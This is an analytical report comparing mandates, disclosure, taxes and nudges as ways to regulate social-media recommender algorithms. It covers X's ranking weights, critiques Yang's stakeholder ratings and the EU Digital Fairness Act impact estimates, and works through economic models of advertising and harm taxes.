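# Regulating recommender algorithms: mandates, disclosure, taxes and nudges compared on cost, effectiveness and political acceptability

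## How a feed is ranked, and the four kinds of tool for regulating it

A recommender algorithm is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a platform. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) use one to fill their main feeds, and online shops, music services and news sites use them too. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement is anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching. Instagram and Twitter switched to engagement-based ranking in 2016, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

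Governments have begun to regulate this software because they link it to harms. The EU Digital Services Act (DSA) treats the design of recommender algorithms as a factor in several risks to society. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) lists these risks as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and minors. The DSA's strictest duties fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

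Researchers dispute how large these harms are. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, called the evidence on adolescent wellbeing and on polarization mixed. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, concluded that a change in ranking can alter how often users report experiences such as harassment, but seldom changes wellbeing or polarization enough for a typical experiment to detect. But platforms usually test a new feature for only a week or two, and an effect too small to detect in a test could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

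### From candidate posts to an ordered list

No platform can run its most computationally demanding models on every post for every user, so the software first assembles a pool of candidates, and only posts in that pool can appear in the feed. In the code that X published in 2023, the pool held roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user follows, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026). For the main part of the Facebook feed, Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a pool of all posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, minus posts flagged for breaking the platform's rules. For video, a lightweight model also picks about 1,000 candidates before the prediction models start work, according to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*. Filters also remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that come from blocked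 accounts.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. X (2026) lists fifteen such reactions in the documentation for its code, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, blocking the author and reporting the post. The estimates are based on the user's own past reactions. Under EU data protection law, this is profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

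The software then combines the predictions into one score per post. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of reply × probability of reply) + (weight of repost × probability of repost) + …

Reactions that signal dislike, such as a block or a report, carry negative weights. The software scores every candidate, sorts the list by score and shows the top of it. Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities in the formula, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which are the platform's own judgment of what each reaction is worth and which it can easily change.

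A small example shows how much can depend on that judgment. Suppose a user has two candidate posts, A (a question about a local election) and B (a joke), and the model predicts three reactions to each. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are X's. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply at 5.0. The last column uses the new reply weight but keeps the other two at their 2023 values.

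| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, election question | 10% | 5% | 20% | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| B, joke | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1.125 | 0.70 |

With the old reply weight, post A scores 13.5 × 0.10 + 1.0 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.50 and ranks first. With the new weight, the joke ranks first, although the posts and the user are the same. The order flips when the reply weight drops below 6.

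The reversal happens only when two posts attract different mixes of reactions, and the effect across a whole feed can be much smaller. Li and Gao simulated X's ranking using posts about the 2024 US election, then applied the August 2026 weights. The order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders, where 1 means no change.

The weights are also easy to misread. They multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August 2026 code, rebuts a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing the size of the report weight (−234) by the like weight (0.5). Reports are rare, so the weight has to be large for a tiny probability to make any difference. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers the score by 0.234.

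The same code then adjusts the sum. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, and a second post by the same author keeps 62.5%. Stray and colleagues describe this kind of re-ranking as a common way for platforms to keep a feed varied.

In the last step, the model learns from what users do with their feeds. Each user's actions are added to the record the model uses for its next predictions, and platforms train their models on the reactions of all users together. If jokes rank high, more people see and react to them, which gives the model more evidence that jokes get reactions. According to an expert comment in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, emotional content, insults and disinformation draw quick reactions, so a model trained on reactions can end up favouring populist and right-wing accounts without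 any programmer writing that preference into the code. The comment bases this on how the training works and does not measure the effect.

### Four families of tools

A government that wants a different feed can intervene at several points in this process. The tools fall into four families.

| Family | What it is | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Mandates | Legal duties or bans on the platform, backed by penalties | The weights and the data |
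| Disclosure and education | Information that platforms give to users, researchers or regulators, or that someone teaches to users | What people know about the feed |
| Economic instruments | Taxes, fees, subsidies and other prices that change what a choice costs or earns | The firm's profit |
| Nudges | Changes in how choices are presented, such as a default or a reminder, that leave every option open at little cost | The user's choice on the screen |

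A mandate can apply to any step. A law could forbid the use of a child's viewing history, cap a weight, or oblige the platform to offer a feed ordered without profiling. Without profiling, the model can't tell one user from another, so the feed falls back on something like date order or overall popularity. Rules about weights are harder to get right. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights in their simulation, and 74.3% of them widened the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources over posts linking to credible ones. They had more success changing the formula itself. Adding a gate that lowers the score of any post unlikely to attract replies or quotes cut the share of exposure going to low-credibility posts by about 8% at the stricter settings. This is a simulation of one platform's 2023 design, but it suggests that a legislator who orders "less weight on likes" may not get the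 intended result.

Disclosure does not change the ranking formula. It works only if somebody acts on the information, such as a user who changes a setting, a researcher who finds a fault, or a regulator who opens a case. Platforms also disclose information voluntarily. X released its code, and its August 2026 update lets users check their own posts for restrictions, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*.

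Economic instruments affect the feed less directly. Cunningham and colleagues separate a company's overall goals, such as revenue and daily users, from the terms in its ranking formula. A tax acts on the overall goals and leaves engineers to find whichever weights on those terms are then most profitable, so its effect on the feed depends on its design. If a platform owes money for each unit of harm (a Pigouvian tax), weights that cause less harm become more profitable. A gross-receipts tax takes a share of revenue, with no deduction for costs, whatever the feed shows.

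The scheme comes from *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons*, a 1998 policy studies book that sorts the instruments of government into regulation (the stick), economic means (the carrot) and information (the sermon). The carrot label is slightly misleading, because economic means include taking money away as well as giving it. There are many rival schemes. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists one by McDonnell and Elmore, who divide policy into mandates, inducements, capacity building and system change, and another by Kirschen with 62 sub-categories. The simpler scheme has an advantage for feeds because each of its categories affects a different part of the ranking business.

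Nudges joined the list later. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word in a 2008 book, using it for any way of setting up a choice that steers people without forcing them. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (Jesse and Jannach, 2020) gives the default setting as an example, since users remain free to pick something else. It also points out that a ranked list is itself a nudge, because it puts some options first and hides others, and that no way of presenting options is entirely neutral. Even date order favours accounts that post often. A regulator who adds a nudge to a feed is therefore adding it to one that the platform has already built in.

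### Tools that fit two families

The policy scholar Michael Howlett complains that pairs like carrots and sticks encourage "blunt thinking" about policy instruments. His complaint partly applies here, because many laws belong to two families at once. This report classifies such laws by what they do to the platform, then describes what they do to the user.

A mandated default is a setting that the law requires the platform to switch on but lets the user switch off. For example, a law might require every new account to start with a non-profiled feed. This is a mandate for the platform, which faces penalties if it refuses, and a nudge for the user, who can return to the personalized feed in a few taps. The platform's lawyers will fight the requirement, but its effect on what people see depends on how many users keep the default.

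Compulsory warning labels work the same way. A law that requires an app to show a health warning each time someone opens it forces the platform to alter its service, so the label is a mandate. For users, who may read or ignore it, the label is information. Evidence on whether people take notice of labels therefore belongs with the evidence on information, even though the legal dispute is about compulsion.

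Nearly all disclosure rules are legal duties, so the disclosure category would be almost empty if every legal duty counted as a mandate. The classification therefore depends on what the law requires. A mandate makes the platform change the feed, its settings or its screens, while a disclosure rule only makes it hand over information about how it works, for instance in its terms and conditions or in a report to a regulator.

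A similar distinction separates fines from taxes. A fine is part of the mandate it enforces because a platform owes it only for breaking a rule, whereas a platform owes a tax even if it has broken none. Court-ordered damages belong with taxes and fees because they put a price on harm after it happens.

### What to compare

Comparing the families takes four criteria: cost, effectiveness, political acceptability and administrative operability.

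A comparison of costs has to cover who bears them as well as how large they are. The state pays for inspectors and court cases. The platform pays for engineering work, and people often use its service less. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms assigned users to feeds ordered largely by date, those users spent substantially less time there and were less likely to keep coming back, and that the gap lasted for months or years. Users may also have to click more, enjoy their feed less, or pay higher prices if the platform passes a tax on.

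A tool's effectiveness depends on the outcome measured. It may change exposure (which items people see), time (how long they stay), attitudes (for example, how they feel about political opponents) or wellbeing, and it can improve one while worsening another. Some platform experiments have found that a date-ordered feed can reduce time on the platform but show people more untrustworthy posts. This happens because the usual ranking formula also demotes low-quality material. Effectiveness also depends on uptake. Cunningham and colleagues note that few users use the ranking controls that platforms already offer, so a legal right to a different feed may change almost nobody's exposure.

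Political acceptability is how far the public, governments and affected firms support, tolerate or oppose a tool. These groups can disagree, so a measure that voters like may still spend years in court because firms oppose it.

Administrative operability is how readily an agency can define, check and enforce a tool. A law capping the reply weight at 5, for example, would be easy to write but hard to enforce. In the code release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, all 30 ranking weights defaulted to zero, and the real values sat in a configuration outside the release. They counted 13 places where the public code depends on something X did not publish. Even if the code were complete, outsiders could not confirm that X was running it. Platforms also adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observed in 2023. On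 20 October 2026, about two months after X published its new weights, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes. A duty to offer a date-ordered feed is much simpler to check, since an inspector can open the app and look.

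## Comparisons made on paper: expert scores and official impact assessments

Before a government uses any of these tools, experts can rate each one against the four criteria above, or officials can estimate its costs and benefits in money. These comparisons are quick and can include tools that no country has tried. But the results depend on what the assessor assumes about how firms and users will react, so it helps to check whether they change under different assumptions.

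*Information Cocoons on Social Media* (Yang, 2024) rates tools from three of the four families on these same criteria. Its target is the information cocoon, Cass Sunstein's name for an information diet that contains little except views a person already holds. Yang assumes that recommender algorithms create cocoons and does not try to measure them. A high effectiveness rating therefore means that Yang expects a tool to make feeds more varied, not that the tool would reduce a measured harm.

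### Training, taxing and nudging

Yang lists all four families but drops mandates in one sentence, because the companies, their investors and their advertisers would probably fight them. Yang then uses one tool to represent each of the other three families.

Training means school courses that teach pupils to notice their own biases and to recognise half-truths and fake news. Taxing means charging technology companies for the right to use people's data. Yang compares this to a club, where members pay to get in and one member's use does not stop another's. Nudging gives users a choice between two versions of the feed, which Yang names after the pills in *The Matrix*. The "red pill" version adds varied topics and dissenting opinions, and the "blue pill" version leaves the user in the cocoon.

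Yang first estimated how six groups would react to training, taxing and nudging, using scores from −3 to +3. Social media companies and investors each score 0 on training, −3 on taxing and −1 on nudging. Advertisers score 0, −2 and −1, and the audience scores 0, +1 and 0. Governments score −3 on training, because they pay for schools and other departments would defend their own budgets, but +3 on taxing and +2 on nudging. Academics score +2 on all three. The totals are −1 for training, −2 for taxing and +1 for nudging.

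Yang then rated each tool on the four criteria:

- Training has a high cost, medium effectiveness, high political acceptability and low to medium administrative operability.
- Taxing has a low cost, low to medium effectiveness, and low acceptability and operability.
- Nudging has a low to medium cost, medium to high effectiveness, medium acceptability and medium to high operability.

Yang concludes that nudging suits the widest range of countries, mainly because it changes the algorithm directly. Where a government can impose harsher measures, Yang would combine the tools, using tax revenue to pay for training and the tax itself as leverage to get companies to accept nudges.

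### The case for nudging

Yang starts with two classic objections to governments steering people for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued that outsiders know too little about a person's situation to interfere unless somebody else is at risk. Friedrich Hayek argued that markets draw on scattered knowledge that no planner can gather. Yang replies that people make predictable mistakes, such as putting off a small effort that would bring a large gain later. Firms that exploit those mistakes beat firms that don't, so competition makes the problem worse.

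Somebody has to arrange the options anyway, as Jesse and Jannach pointed out about ranked lists. For Yang, the only question is whether a company or a public body does it. A nudge also leaves people free to choose, which matters because no single feed would suit everyone's tastes.

The rest of the case is that most people leave settings alone, so whoever picks the default largely decides the outcome, and that people copy each other. Yang suggests putting a small pill mark on each user's profile, so that the blue pill's poor reputation would push people towards the red one. This goes further than a nudge as defined above, since it penalizes one of the options with public shame.

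Yang acknowledges that officials make mistakes too and that some serve powerful interests. Yang also warns that a state that helps design a ranking formula could use it for hidden censorship, and that a rule covering only some platforms leaves the others free to carry on as before.

### What happens when the scores change

The most serious problem is that Yang twice says the default should be the blue pill, which is the cocoon the paper sets out to end. If Yang's argument about inertia is right, most users would then stay in the cocoon and the nudge would do very little. Yang also expects the companies to resist this default, which is odd, because it would leave their current feeds in place.

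Perhaps Yang meant the red pill. That would explain both the resistance and the good rating for effectiveness, but it would make the opposition scores look too mild. A platform that had to start every user on a less tailored feed would risk losing revenue, which would matter to its investors and advertisers too. If the companies, investors and advertisers each scored nudging at −2 instead of −1, its total would fall from +1 to −2. Training would then come first, and nudging would tie with taxing for last place.

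The totals also weight every group equally. Yang describes each group's power (its capacity to mobilise resources) but does not include it in the totals. The companies, investors, advertisers and governments have very high power, academics medium to high, and the audience low to medium. If these levels are weighted at 3, 2 and 1, nudging still ranks first, at +1 against −5 for training and −10 for taxing.

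Companies, investors and advertisers all want a profitable feed, yet they make up three of the six groups in the sum. Counting them as one group, with the companies' scores, lifts taxing from last place to a tie for first.

| Tool | Yang's totals | Industry opposes nudging at −2 | Weighted by power | Industry counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Taxing | −2 | −2 | −10 | +3 |
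| Nudging | +1 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

Training's total is negative only because Yang scored governments at −3, assuming that ministries would fight over the school budget. If that score were −1, training would tie with nudging in Yang's original sum.

The ratings on the four criteria have similar problems. Yang admits setting them "somewhat arbitrarily" and not from data. Training gets the best rating for political acceptability, although its stakeholder total is lower than nudging's. Yang writes that training is not difficult to operate, then rates its operability low to medium. The low cost rating for taxing counts only the public budget, where a tax brings money in, and leaves out what platforms and their customers would pay. Yang also counts industry resistance against taxing twice, as the reason for its low ratings on both acceptability and operability.

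The comparison supports fairly modest conclusions. Taxing and nudging act on the feed or on the firm, while training acts on neither and works slowly. Firms will probably object more to a tax than to an optional setting. However, small changes to numbers that nobody measured alter the ranking of the three tools.

### The missing row for mandates

Yang's reason for leaving out mandates applies to taxes too, yet Yang kept taxes in the comparison even though they have the lowest possible score from companies and investors. If mandates had the same six scores as taxes, both would total −2. If governments scored mandates slightly lower, say +2 instead of +3 because mandates raise no revenue, mandates would total −3.

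Yang's preferred tool, the red-pill feed, also needs a mandate. By Yang's account, platforms profit from the cocoon, so they have little reason to build such a feed unless a law requires it. That law would make the feed a mandated default, which puts it partly in the category Yang excluded, so part of the backlash against mandates should count against it.

A single row for all mandates would hide large differences between them on the four criteria. An optional date-ordered feed is easy to check but may change little. A cap on a ranking weight is hard to check and could backfire. Requiring platforms to keep a feature off until a user asks for it would probably have a larger effect than either, because users tend to keep default settings, and would meet the most resistance from firms. Yang rates nudging as effective because it changes the algorithm directly, but by the same reasoning many mandates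 would rate at least as high.

Yang's method has no way to settle how large any of these effects would be. Official impact assessments try to do so in money.

### The Digital Fairness Act in euros

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer law that would make services offer an off switch for features such as autoplay. It also covers manipulative screen designs (dark patterns), influencer marketing, unfair personalisation, spending in games, misleading prices and contract terms. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it.

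The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the law could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). *Digitale Fairness* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that businesses would pay €678 million a year. On these figures, the benefits are about twenty times the costs.

The Chinese newspaper article *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (roughly, "The EU Hems In Algorithm Addiction"; 张, 2026) reported that the Commission expects consumers to avoid €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035. The €13.7 billion a year includes lost time as well as financial losses. The €678 million is recurring compliance spending, after the Commission removed overlaps between the measures.

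These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit comes from saving time. Spread evenly over ten or eleven years, €88.4 billion comes to between €8.0 billion and €8.8 billion a year. That leaves €4.9 billion to €5.7 billion a year for lost time, or about two fifths of the total. But the Act could not prevent losses in 2025 or 2026, because it would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If the savings all fall between 2028 and 2035, they come to about €11.1 billion a year, and lost time falls to €2.6 billion, or about a fifth. Discounting future savings would change these shares again.

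Officials usually price lost time by multiplying the number of hours by a value per hour. 张 reports neither number. At an illustrative price of €10 an hour, the range from €2.6 billion to €5.7 billion equals 260 million to 570 million hours a year, or about 35 to 75 minutes for each of the EU's 450 million residents. Either the Commission counts very few screen hours as lost, or it puts a low price on them. At €1 an hour, the same range would mean six to thirteen hours a year each.

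The estimated financial savings also depend on a much larger estimate of harm than the Commission's earlier one. Its 2024 Fitness Check of existing consumer law put the financial harm from online problems at €7.9 billion a year or more, without counting lost time or mental harm, according to the European Commission's *Call for evidence DFA*. Eleven years of that harm come to €86.9 billion, nearly the same as the €88.4 billion that the Act should save. Since no law stops every breach, the true harm must be well above €7.9 billion a year if the new estimate is right. That is possible, because the earlier figure was a minimum.

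### How much of this concerns feeds

Both totals cover the whole package, so a regulator can learn very little about ranking from either. A large part of the costs probably falls on ordinary web shops, because the ban on manipulative design applies to every trader with an online interface, and Seyfferth wrote about the €678 million for shops and subscription sellers. 张 gives no separate figure for addictive design.

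Even a separate figure would not cover ranking. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Act's article on addictive design lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (rewards for coming back every day) and certain interactions with AI. These features keep people in the feed but do not decide which post comes first.

The €678 million cost figure also leaves out the sales that ad-funded platforms lose when people switch off autoplay and leave earlier, which is probably the cost platforms care about most. It counts only firms' recurring compliance costs, so it excludes one-off spending on redesign too.

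The estimates may not match the proposal either. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted, but the proposed law has no such ban. If the €13.7 billion includes the ban's benefits, it is too high for the law as written, and so is the €678 million if it includes a share for the ban.

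The Commission also considered a stronger rule that would turn attention-holding features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights. The remaining proposal is largely an off switch for features that start on. Yang's blue-pill default has the same structure, and both raise doubts about how many people will ever change the setting.

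The Commission had some sign that the stronger rule would be popular. Among respondents to its public consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of public opinion because respondents chose to take part, and the European Commission's *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) warns that the responses do not represent the EU population.

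### Why benefits are harder to estimate than costs

Officials estimate a compliance cost from the number of firms, the staff hours each would need and staff wages. Firms know these figures fairly well, although they have a reason to exaggerate them. Any mistake also shows up in the firms' budgets soon after the law takes effect.

A benefit estimate has a longer chain. For a rule on addictive design, a simple version is:

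benefit = people affected × unwanted hours per person × share of those hours the rule prevents × value of an hour

If each of the four numbers in the chain is 25% too high, the errors multiply and the estimated benefit is almost two and a half times the true figure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that autoplay and endless scrolling take up ten unwanted hours a year for each of 100 million people, and that an hour is worth €10. The harm is then €10 billion a year. A law that turns the features off by default prevents €8 billion of that harm if 80% of people leave them off. A law that only requires an off switch prevents €0.5 billion if 5% of people use it. Engineers would do much the same work under both laws, so compliance costs would be similar, but the benefit would differ by a factor of sixteen, entirely because of the assumptions about behaviour.

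The number of unwanted hours is even harder to estimate. People enjoy some of the time they spend scrolling, and a law that shortens that time takes some enjoyment away from them. The think tank ITIF (2026) criticised the proposal on this point, objecting that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. It also argued that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

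The complaint about clinical evidence is weaker against the time estimate than it first looks, because people can lose time they would rather have kept without having a disorder, just as they can overspend without being addicted to shopping. The argument about books is stronger, because pricing lost time requires deciding which hours people regret, and viewing records don't show that. Researchers can survey people, or remove a feature and see whether they want it back, but a total for the whole EU still requires extrapolating from those answers to hundreds of millions of users.

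DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter* (2026) also challenged the evidence for the Act, arguing that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's assessments, had found it insufficiently robust. The opinion that the letter cites dates from October 2024 and concerns the Fitness Check, so it applies to the older estimate of €7.9 billion, not the €13.7 billion estimate that came two years later. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre also describes an unsettled field in *Addictive online design* (2026), which reviews what researchers know about the effectiveness of different policy measures, including the gaps and the points in dispute.

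Such numbers are better used to test how wrong they could be before the decision changed. For the Act as a whole, the benefits could be 95% lower than the Commission estimates and still match the recurring costs to business. The case for the package is therefore fairly robust even to large errors, as long as the costs that the Commission left out are small.

The margin for the whole package does not apply to each part. Bans on fake notifications and obstructive cancellation screens could provide most of the benefit while the off switch provided almost none. In the invented example, an off switch that cost platforms €100 million a year would pay for itself if 1% of people used it. If it spared each user only one unwanted hour a year instead of ten, 10% would have to use it. Neither calculation includes lost advertising sales.

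## Economic models: which taxes and rules would change the ranking

The Commission had to assume how people and firms would react to its law. Economists try to derive the firms' reactions from a model instead. They write down what a platform would earn from each possible way of ranking, assume it picks the most profitable one, and work out how a tax or a mandate would change that choice. A reader can then change one assumption and see how the result changes.

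### A platform that picks one weight

Imagine a platform that can adjust only one part of its ranking formula, a weight *a* between 0 and 1 on predicted viewing time. A higher weight keeps people watching longer, although each increase adds less time than the one before. It also brings in more posts that hold people's attention but leave them worse off. With invented numbers:

minutes per user per day = 40 + 40a − 20a²

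harmful minutes (part of that total) = 10a²

Each minute earns the platform $0.02 from advertising. Viewing time rises with a until a = 1, so an untaxed platform sets a = 1. Each user then spends 60 minutes a day in the feed, 10 of them harmful, and brings in $1.20.

If the government charges a fee of 10 cents per user per day, the platform owes the same amount at every weight, so a = 1 still earns the most. A 10% gross-receipts tax does not change the choice either, because it takes the same share of revenue at every weight. The platform keeps $1.08 at a = 1 and $1.04 at a = 2/3.

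A Pigouvian tax of $0.02 per harmful minute does change the choice. The platform's profit becomes

0.02 × (40 + 40a − 20a²) − 0.02 × 10a² = 0.02 × (40 + 40a − 30a²)

which is highest where 40 − 60a = 0, at a = 2/3. Viewing time falls by less than 4%, to 57.8 minutes, while harmful minutes fall by more than half, to 4.4. Near a = 1, the last bit of weight adds almost no viewing time but a lot of harm, so the platform gives it up cheaply.

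A mandate that caps the weight at 2/3 produces exactly the same feed. The difference is in who ends up with the money.

| Policy | Weight | Minutes | Harmful minutes | Platform keeps | Government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60 | 10 | $1.20 | $0 |
| Fee of $0.10 per user | 1 | 60 | 10 | $1.10 | $0.10 |
| 10% gross-receipts tax | 1 | 60 | 10 | $1.08 | $0.12 |
| $0.02 per harmful minute | 0.67 | 57.8 | 4.4 | $1.07 | $0.09 |
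| Cap on the weight at 2/3 | 0.67 | 57.8 | 4.4 | $1.16 | $0 |

The cap costs the platform about 4 cents per user per day and the harm tax about 13 cents, so a firm that expects one or the other should prefer the cap. Raising the tax from one cent to four cents per harmful minute lowers the weight the platform picks from 0.8 to 0.5, which cuts harmful minutes from 6.4 to 2.5.

### When ranking costs money or users leave

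The gross-receipts tax has no effect on the feed in this example partly because ranking is free. If a heavier weight instead required bigger models and more computing, costing 8a cents per user per day, the untaxed platform would choose a = 0.9. A 10% gross-receipts tax would lower that to 0.89, because the tax applies to the extra revenue with no deduction for the extra cost.

A gross-receipts tax does reduce the weight, but very inefficiently. Lowering the weight to 0.8 would require a 50% tax, which would collect 59 cents per user per day. A harm tax of half a cent per harmful minute would achieve the same weight and collect about 3 cents.

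Users may also leave. If each harmful minute a day drives away 1% of users, the platform picks a weight of about 0.76 without any policy, since it loses the ad revenue from those users. A gross-receipts tax still changes nothing if ranking is free, but the fee per user now makes the feed slightly worse. A 10-cent fee raises the weight to about 0.78, because the platform earns less from each user and has less reason to keep them.

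### Taxes that push platforms away from advertising

A gross-receipts tax can also work if it applies only to advertising and the platform has another way to earn money. Suppose the platform in the example could earn $1.00 per user per day from subscriptions instead of $1.20 from ads. A 10% tax on ad revenue leaves it $1.08, so it keeps the ads. A 20% tax leaves it $0.96, so it switches. The threshold is one sixth, or about 17%, and any lower rate raises money without changing the platform's choice.

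Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2025), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, find a similar threshold in a much more detailed model. Their platform mixes entertainment with ads for a firm's product. The ads carry some information about whether the product suits a user, but sometimes make an unsuitable product look good. Sophisticated users allow for this, while naive users underestimate how often it happens.

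If the platform must choose between a free plan with ads and a paid plan without them, it usually chooses the free plan and fills it with ads aimed at naive users, who then buy too much. Sophisticated users avoid the platform but still lose, because the advertiser raises its price for everybody when naive users want more of the product. Competition between advertisers does not solve the problem. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until neither made a profit, but ads persuade different users that different products suit them, so both firms can charge more.

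Acemoglu and colleagues work out two taxes for this market. The more precise one applies only to advertising above a threshold per user, and the government combines it with subsidies to the firm and the platform. It requires the government to count ads and know where to set the threshold. The simpler one is a flat tax on ad revenue. It makes users better off on the whole if the rate is high enough, mainly by pushing the platform towards subscriptions.

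They describe their policy analysis as qualitative and do not estimate how high that rate is, so a government cannot tell from the model whether it would need 15% or 60%. The model also gives no reason to expect much from a tax of a few per cent. The platform in the model chooses how many ads to show but not how to rank posts, and each user's total time on it is fixed, so the model alone does not show that a platform without ads would have a better feed.

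*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) is about content that makes users worse off but keeps them on the platform longer. In the model, an ad-funded platform can profit from showing such content because it sells users' time to advertisers. A subscription platform has no reason to show it, because people will pay less for a feed that harms them.

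The assumption that harmful content holds attention has some experimental support. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues found that hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced the time people spent on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

The result for subscriptions is weaker for social media than for a service like Netflix. People pay for a social network partly because other people are active there. In the online appendix, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues show that a subscription platform may still display harmful content if that content raises total activity and many of the platform's users are not very sensitive to price. These conditions could hold for the largest social networks, which governments most want to change.

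### Romer's progressive tax

The economist Paul Romer designed a tax to push the largest firms away from advertising. He first proposed it in a 2019 newspaper article, and his later version would tax revenue from digital ads shown to people in the United States. A firm would pay nothing on its first $5 billion a year, 5% on the next slice, and rising rates after that, reaching more than 70% on revenue over $60 billion. Based on 2021 projections, Twitter would have paid nothing, Microsoft about $0.1 billion, and Google and Facebook nearly all of the total.

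Romer wants the firms to avoid the tax by replacing ads with subscriptions or splitting into smaller companies. A firm with $60 billion in US ad revenue would owe about $22 billion a year. Splitting into two equal companies would cut the combined bill to $10 billion.

Splitting the firm to reduce its tax removes much of the pressure to switch from advertising to subscriptions. The undivided firm keeps $38 billion after tax, so it would gain by switching if subscriptions brought in more than that at the same cost. After a split, the two companies keep $50 billion between them, so subscriptions would have to bring in more than $50 billion. Each company would also still have a reason to rank for viewing time.

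Romer also calculated a schedule that never goes above 50% but raises about the same $22 billion from the undivided firm. Under that schedule, splitting the firm would save only $7.5 billion. He prefers the steeper schedule because his main concern is the political power of very large firms. A government that mainly wanted to change the feed would have reason to choose the flatter one, since splitting would be a less attractive way to reduce the tax.

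The *Digital Ad Tax Policy Brief* (2024), published at MIT, is closer to that second aim. It argues that companies that rely on ad revenue have to keep people highly engaged for long periods, and it proposes a tax to discourage digital advertising itself.

### Rival platforms

Breaking up large platforms could make feeds worse. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models features, such as endless scrolling, that make a service less attractive to join but harder to put down. When people have little time to spare, a single platform already gets all of it and gains nothing from adding such features. Two competing platforms add them to take time from each other, and users are worse off than under a monopoly.

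When people have plenty of time, the result reverses and competition helps. A monopolist makes its service more addictive until users are almost ready to quit, whereas a rival gives them somewhere else to go.

Ichihashi and Kim also study a mandate that limits the total time a person can spend on platforms. If there is only one platform, it has no reason to add addictive features when the limit equals the time people would spend on the service without them. With several platforms, a limit on total time can't eliminate these features entirely, because the platforms still compete for shares of the permitted time. A separate limit for each platform would work better. Self-imposed limits won't solve the problem, because one person's limit doesn't affect how a platform designs its service.

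If addictive features cost money to build, platforms can spend heavily on taking users' time from each other, and all of them can earn more under a shared rule that stops this competition. A cap that binds every large platform may therefore face less opposition than one that binds only some.

Charging users also removes the addictive features in this model, but users do not always benefit. If the total time people spend is fixed and there are at least two platforms, they are better off with free, somewhat addictive services than with better ones they have to pay for. A tax that pushes platforms to subscriptions could therefore improve the feed and still leave users worse off.

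### Caps and informed users

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, compare a cap on harmful content with awareness campaigns and with measures that help smaller rivals. In their model, an established platform competes with a newcomer, and each decides how much harmful content to show. Some users consider the harm when choosing a platform, and the others ignore it.

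In the worked example, suppose informed users leave for a rival if they see more than 2.5 harmful minutes a day, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5 and 55 minutes of viewing. The platform can keep everyone for 55 minutes, or raise the weight to 1 and keep only the uninformed users for 60. Keeping everyone produces more total viewing once informed users make up more than a twelfth of users. If their share rises from 5% to 10%, harmful minutes fall from 10 to 2.5 a day for the platform's users, including uninformed ones. Education can therefore change the feed, an effect missing from Yang's ratings. This happens only if informed people leave, but many people who know that a feed is bad for them keep using it.

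In this model, a cap or an awareness campaign can also make it more profitable for the established platform to keep every user. Users then get a better feed, but the platform may end up with the whole market. Banchio and colleagues warn that this could make it harder for new platforms to enter later.

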